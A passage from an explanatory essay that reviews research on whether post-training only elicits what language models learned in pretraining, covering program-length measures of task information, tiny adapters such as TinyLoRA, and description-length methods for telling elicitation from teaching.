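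The same algorithm on the same task therefore produced results that favour different sides of the dispute. The Qwen3 model with 300 mixed examples could already solve most of the problems within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning made it reliable, as the strong formulation predicts. With 100 examples, most of the problems the model could solve after reinforcement learning were ones it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. It learned to combine F and G through a little supervised tuning and a lot of practice, both of which are post-training. One can still say that nearly all of the model's skill came from pretraining, because rearranging digits is a tiny part of what it can do. The weak formulation has no such defence if "alignment" means all post-training, because the model became much better at solving the problems in both cases. If "alignment" means only chat tuning, none of these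 experiments tests the weak formulation.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to the leading companies' models. Qu's models all have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the largest that Yue and colleagues tested has 32 billion. Bansal and colleagues call a test at the largest scale "essential future work". Yue and colleagues also suggest that models might exceed the limits of their base models through longer training, better exploration and many rounds of interaction with an environment. The experiments here mostly gave a model one attempt at a short problem and a reward at the end, so they provide little evidence about a model that spends hours using tools and learns from the results.

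## Measuring how much information adaptation needs

Pass@k depends on how many attempts one allows, so it can't establish how much of a skill a model had before post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measure how much information one must add to a model for it to reach a given score. If a few hundred bytes are enough, nearly everything the task requires must already have been in the model.

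### The shortest program that reaches a score

Their definition starts from a task, which consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring outputs. In grade-school maths, one input might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, and the rule gives 1 to the answer "five" and 0 to a wrong answer. The score of a program $P$ on a task $T$ is its average over the inputs:

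$$\text{score}_T(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[S(x,P(x))\big]$$

The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

This extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because one line of code can print it, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a version for tasks, where the inputs can be endless and a program can do well without being perfect.

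A program that solved 90% of word problems by itself would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. But if the program can also use the weights $\theta$ of a language model, it may need to do little more than ask the model the right way. The complexity given the model, $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with this help. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

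$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

The redefined hypothesis is that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a relatively short program gets a relatively high score once it can use a pretrained model. The tasks must be complex because a trivial task needs only a short program with or without a model, so it would satisfy the rest of the definition without being evidence about pretraining.

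### Turning prompts, data and adapters into programs

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound on the complexity. The researchers therefore wrote many programs in Python and recorded the length and score of each. The length included the script and its data files, but not the language model or any software libraries.

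Some of the programs contain a compressed prompt. Each of these programs decompresses its prompt, puts it in front of each question and passes both to the model. The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses the model's predictions. A token that the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes little space.

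Other programs contain training examples, compressed in the same way. When such a program runs, it decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and continues with the next batch. After the last batch, it answers the test questions. It doesn't need to store the tuned weights, because it recreates them from the examples.

A third kind of program stores changes to the weights. The usual method is LoRA, which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thinnest pair contains 8,192 numbers in total. At 16 bits each, that is 16 kilobytes, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. The researchers also tried a variant that learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them. As a baseline, they used a complete copy of the retrained model.

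Only the finished program counts towards the length. An adapter found by searching for a month with a huge dataset has the same length as it would if someone had guessed it.

### From 545 bytes to 6.2 gigabytes

The researchers tested Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, each taken after the first stage of pretraining and before midtraining. The tasks were grade-school maths, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys rules such as using no commas. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a reference translation.

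| Pretrained model | Task | Length of program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Maths | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Maths | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B | Maths | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5%, its best |
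| SmolLM3 | Maths | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

Without any adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on maths, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.63 on translation. The best-scoring programs were mostly prompts at the shortest lengths, compressed training data at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest lengths. The 151-kilobyte program is about the size of one photograph, while the first stage of pretraining for Olmo 3 7B used 23.7 terabytes of text.

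The Python script for a prompting program takes up about 3,700 bits. If the 545-byte (4,358-bit) program is one of these, as its length suggests, the compressed prompt accounts for only about 650 bits, or some 80 bytes. That is too little to hold the rules of arithmetic and the meanings of English words. Part of the improvement probably comes from getting the model to answer in a form that the marking program can recognise, since an untuned model may work out the right number and then carry on writing.

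The 6.2-gigabyte figure at the other extreme is much less informative. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, which take up roughly 50 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the program appears to be a complete copy of the retrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed maths training set at 30 million bits. A program that contained those examples and repeated the same training run would recreate the same weights and be more than a thousand times shorter. Their data programs may not have achieved this because they used different learning rates from the full copies. Their abstract's claim that a pretrained model can require "programs of gigabytes" depends on the methods they tried, and the corresponding figure for Olmo 3 7B was under a megabyte.

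### What post-training changes

To see where the information comes from, the researchers compared three versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B: one with random weights, one after the first stage of pretraining, and one after post-training. The random version of Olmo scored at most 1.1% on maths and 26.6% on IFEval, where a model can follow some of the rules while writing nonsense. With the same methods, the pretrained version reached 67.6% and 68.5%. This is the study's clearest evidence for the role of pretraining, because both versions were tuned on the same data, which barely helped the random version with maths.

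Post-training then greatly shortened the programs, so that bits beyond the first 10,000 made hardly any difference to the scores. It also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the shorter programs as a precise version of the idea that post-training brings back to the surface what a model learned in pretraining. By their own definition, though, the shortening is also a gain in information. The complexity of the task without a model, $C(T_\delta)$, is the same whichever version of the model one uses, so it cancels out when one compares two versions:

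$$I(T_\delta;\theta_{\text{post}})-I(T_\delta;\theta_{\text{pre}})=C(T_\delta\mid\theta_{\text{pre}})-C(T_\delta\mid\theta_{\text{post}})$$

For Olmo 3 7B at a score of 67.6% on maths, the measured lengths fall from about 5 million bits to 10,000 or fewer. Taken at face value, this means later training added about 5 million bits of new information about the task. That is only about 0.6 megabytes, compared with roughly 14 gigabytes for the model's weights, so it still fits the claim that "almost" everything came from pretraining.

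The summary for general readers on the paper's conference page goes further than these results allow when it concludes that the short programs support the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information". The programs show that a pretrained model needs little added information to reach a good score, but they don't measure how much actual post-training adds. No program in the study, not even a full retrained copy, got the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4% on maths.

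The comparison may overstate the effect of post-training, because the developers of both models had included data for grade-school maths and IFEval in that stage. The models had therefore already learned from the kind of examples that a program would otherwise have to supply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another and explains why. They plot the curves for these two tasks but don't give scores in the text or discuss what the curves imply, so this check is weaker evidence than the main results.

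Midtraining also complicates the comparison, because the post-trained versions differ from the pretrained ones by midtraining as well as post-training. For SmolLM3, the stages in between used 3.2 trillion tokens, about 85 times the 37.5 billion used in post-training. Those stages may account for much of the rise from 58.4% to 82.8%. Anyone who counts midtraining as pretraining can therefore credit much of the improvement to pretraining and keep the strong formulation.

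### Replies to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues argued that scores which keep rising with more tuning data count against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a claim about how little information a model needs makes no sense without a target score. Olmo 3 32B reaches 78.4% on maths with a 151-kilobyte program, and none of their longer programs does much better. Solving the remaining fifth of the problems may take far more information, but that wouldn't change the amount needed to reach 78.4%.

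Late saturation is therefore no longer a general objection, because a score that keeps rising with more examples traces out the curve of length against performance. But the hypothesis also no longer predicts any particular curve. If a critic finds that some score needs gigabytes, a defender can always reply that a lower target would have needed less, unless both sides agree on the target beforehand.

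Chen and colleagues concluded that maths tuning is not purely superficial, because retraining only the last layer recovered just part of the improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that they see no reason to restrict "superficial" to knowledge that a change to the last layer can bring out. When they applied the last-layer method to Olmo 3 7B, it also produced programs that were longer and less accurate than others they had found. The length is not surprising, since Llama 2 7B's last layer, for example, takes up 262 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

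They are right that a poor result from the last layer doesn't prove that adaptation requires much information. But Chen and colleagues asked whether the change is shallow rather than small. A small change can still alter more than the choice of words, and their evidence that maths tuning does this still counts against the weak formulation.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues apply the same reasoning to BitDelta, a 2024 method that compresses the difference between a base model and its tuned version to about one bit per weight. BitDelta's developers took this as a sign that tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed maths training set. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own figures, then, such results overstate the information tuning adds, although they write that the results "understate" it.

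### Reasoning with thirteen parameters

The LoRA programs in the study are long because even the thinnest adapter changes many numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, cut that number drastically with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix $W$ as follows:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the few directions in which it acts most strongly. Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. With 13 of these numbers at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes, although it changes matrices throughout the model.

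Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on maths. The average in this table covers six tests, including three that it doesn't show.

| Trained parameters | Grade-school maths | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

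Training just thirteen numbers achieved two-thirds of the average gain from retraining the whole model. The paper's headline result, a rise from 76% to 91% on grade-school maths, comes from a separate experiment that trained only on that kind of problem. Before training, the same model scored 12 points higher in the table's set-up than in this experiment. Much of the headline gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the format this experiment required. The gains on MATH-500 and AIME are harder to explain that way, though AIME has only 30 problems.

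Supervised tuning did much worse at this size, scoring 83% on grade-school maths with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning scored 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised tuning makes a model fit every word of the example answers, including words irrelevant to solving the problem. In reinforcement learning, the useful signal is only whether each answer was right, at most one bit per answer. In the grade-school experiment, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the right-or-wrong results contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

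Morris and colleagues propose an explanation: the model already has the knowledge and "only the *style* has to change", perhaps towards longer answers. Their explanation is nearly LIMA's hypothesis, but their experiments don't separate style from method. An update that makes a model write more may also make it check its work or split a problem into parts. They also found that Llama models needed updates with about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems, which would fit the strong formulation, but differences in architecture could also be responsible.

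Their main results start from an instruction-tuned model, so the ability that 13 parameters brought out could have come from earlier post-training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring the gap between models with only pretraining and fully tuned ones. Training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The pattern held across several kinds of task, not just maths.

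*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) retested TinyLoRA on ten models, several of them base models, and replaced reinforcement learning with a search that uses no gradients. The search tries a set of parameter values, counts how many problems the adapted model solves, and chooses the next set using a statistical model of all the counts so far. With four parameters or fewer, it matched or beat reinforcement learning. On average across the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it needed about 2,000 sampled answers to exceed the final accuracy that reinforcement learning reached after 101,000.

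The search used only right-or-wrong verdicts, not correct solutions, and 2,000 verdicts carry at most 250 bytes of information. The adapted models can hardly have learned their mathematics from so little. The result is most convincing for Qwen's base and maths models, where the search did better than reinforcement learning. The two methods performed about equally on the Llama, Mistral and general DeepSeek base models, but this may mean little if neither method improves such models much with so few parameters.

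### Telling elicitation from teaching

The length of a data program includes everything in the examples, even details that teach the model nothing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that leaves out this surplus. As in a data program, the model predicts each training answer before learning from it, and the cost in bits depends on how surprising the answer is. From the total, they subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new answers:

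$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to encode one answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model just before it trains on that answer, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer with the final model. Suppose four answers take 6, 3, 2 and 1 bits during training, and a typical new answer takes 1 bit with the final model. The four answers take 12 bits in total, and four typical answers would take 4 bits with the final model, so the model has absorbed 8 bits of information that helps with new questions. If the answers are coin flips, each takes 1 bit before and after training, so the result is zero, even though a data program would still have to store every flip.

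Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models to show how elicitation and teaching might differ. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example can show which kind of reply the user wants, and the model then answers thousands of similar questions correctly. Teaching a skill with many separate parts takes more examples, because the training data must include each part at least once. Covering 100 equally common parts takes about 519 random examples on average. Near full coverage, each further example can add more usable information than the one before, whereas in elicitation most of the benefit comes from the earliest examples.

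Models learn format quickly, and the resulting early gains can be mistaken for elicitation of a skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring only the tokens of the answer itself. They present their models as illustrations, not as a full account of how neural networks learn.

*Bits That Count* (2026) tested the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, often only a few bits from a single example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. These results add to those from the short programs by comparing tasks a model was prepared for with tasks it wasn't. The same tuning procedure can evidently elicit a skill or teach one, so the small amounts of information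 in the TinyLoRA experiments are evidence about those models and tasks, not about post-training in general.

### Testing the redefinition

All the lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report are upper bounds, so a shorter program may exist for any of the scores. If 4,358 bits are enough for 72.2%, a better search can only lower the number. But these methods can't show that a skill needs a lot of information, because the researchers may have failed to find a shorter program. They tried to combine stored examples with a few trained parameters and got no improvement, and they say they can't tell whether that means their curves are near the limit or the attempt was a poor one.

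They also never measure $C(T_\delta)$, the complexity without a model, so they can't confirm that their tasks are complex in the required sense. They call this plausible, and it is for any task that depends on understanding English. The random model's 1.1% maths score is some indirect support for it.

The choice of programming language affects the measured program lengths more than the theory suggests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could be thousands of bits, which is negligible for a program of several megabytes but not for one of 545 bytes. The lengths also exclude a lot of code in the software libraries that the programs use. The programs are still tiny compared with the models, but comparisons between the shortest ones are unreliable.

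Even if every measurement were exact, "many complex tasks" would be a weaker claim than "almost entirely". A model might be able to do 2,000 complex tasks, half of which need only a short program after pretraining and half of which need a very long one. The redefined hypothesis would be true of this model, because 1,000 tasks count as many, but the strong formulation would be false, because pretraining supplied only half of the model's skills. Three tasks, or four with e-SNLI, are too few to tell whether a real model is like this one or needs only short programs for almost all of its tasks.

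A short program doesn't establish the weak formulation either. Choosing one option from $m$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 m$ bits, whether the options are layouts or methods of solving a problem. The 80 or so bytes in a prompt are enough to tell a model to put its answer on the last line, or to work through each step before answering, and the second instruction changes which problems it gets right. A short program can also contain a new skill. The rule "move the first digit to the end, then add 3 to the new first digit" fits into 80 bytes, and a model that follows it may never have seen it before.

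The most serious difficulty is that program length doesn't account for running time. A program containing several thousand competition problems, their final answers and the code for reinforcement learning might take up less than a megabyte. Running it could train the base model for weeks before the test, until the model produced methods that it had never produced in any number of attempts. By the definition, this would still count as superficial adaptation. The data programs in the study already do this on a modest scale, since they train the model each time they run. The paper's appendix covers script sizes, training settings and proofs but sets no limit on running time. It mentions running time only to explain why the researchers didn't compress the weight files, which would have added up to two hours each time.

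Unlimited running time can also make a hard task count as simple. A short program can contain both the rules of chess and the code for learning the game through self-play. Playing chess well therefore has low complexity even without a pretrained model, no matter how many games the program must play first. Some variants of Kolmogorov complexity take running time into account, including one by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could adopt a similar measure.

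The omission matters little for facts. A program can't compute who won an election held after the training data ends, so it has to contain that information, which adds to its length. Skills are different because a model can acquire them through practice, which takes time but few bits. The redefinition therefore tests the strong formulation's claim about knowledge better than its claim about capabilities.

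This objection mostly doesn't apply to prompts and tiny adapters, because a program that sets 13 numbers and then answers questions does no learning when it runs. Finding those numbers may have taken tens of thousands of attempts, but the adapted model is still one of at most $2^{208}$ variants of the original, all defined by random matrices that have nothing to do with mathematics. It is very unlikely that any of them would solve competition problems unless the original weights already contained nearly everything needed.
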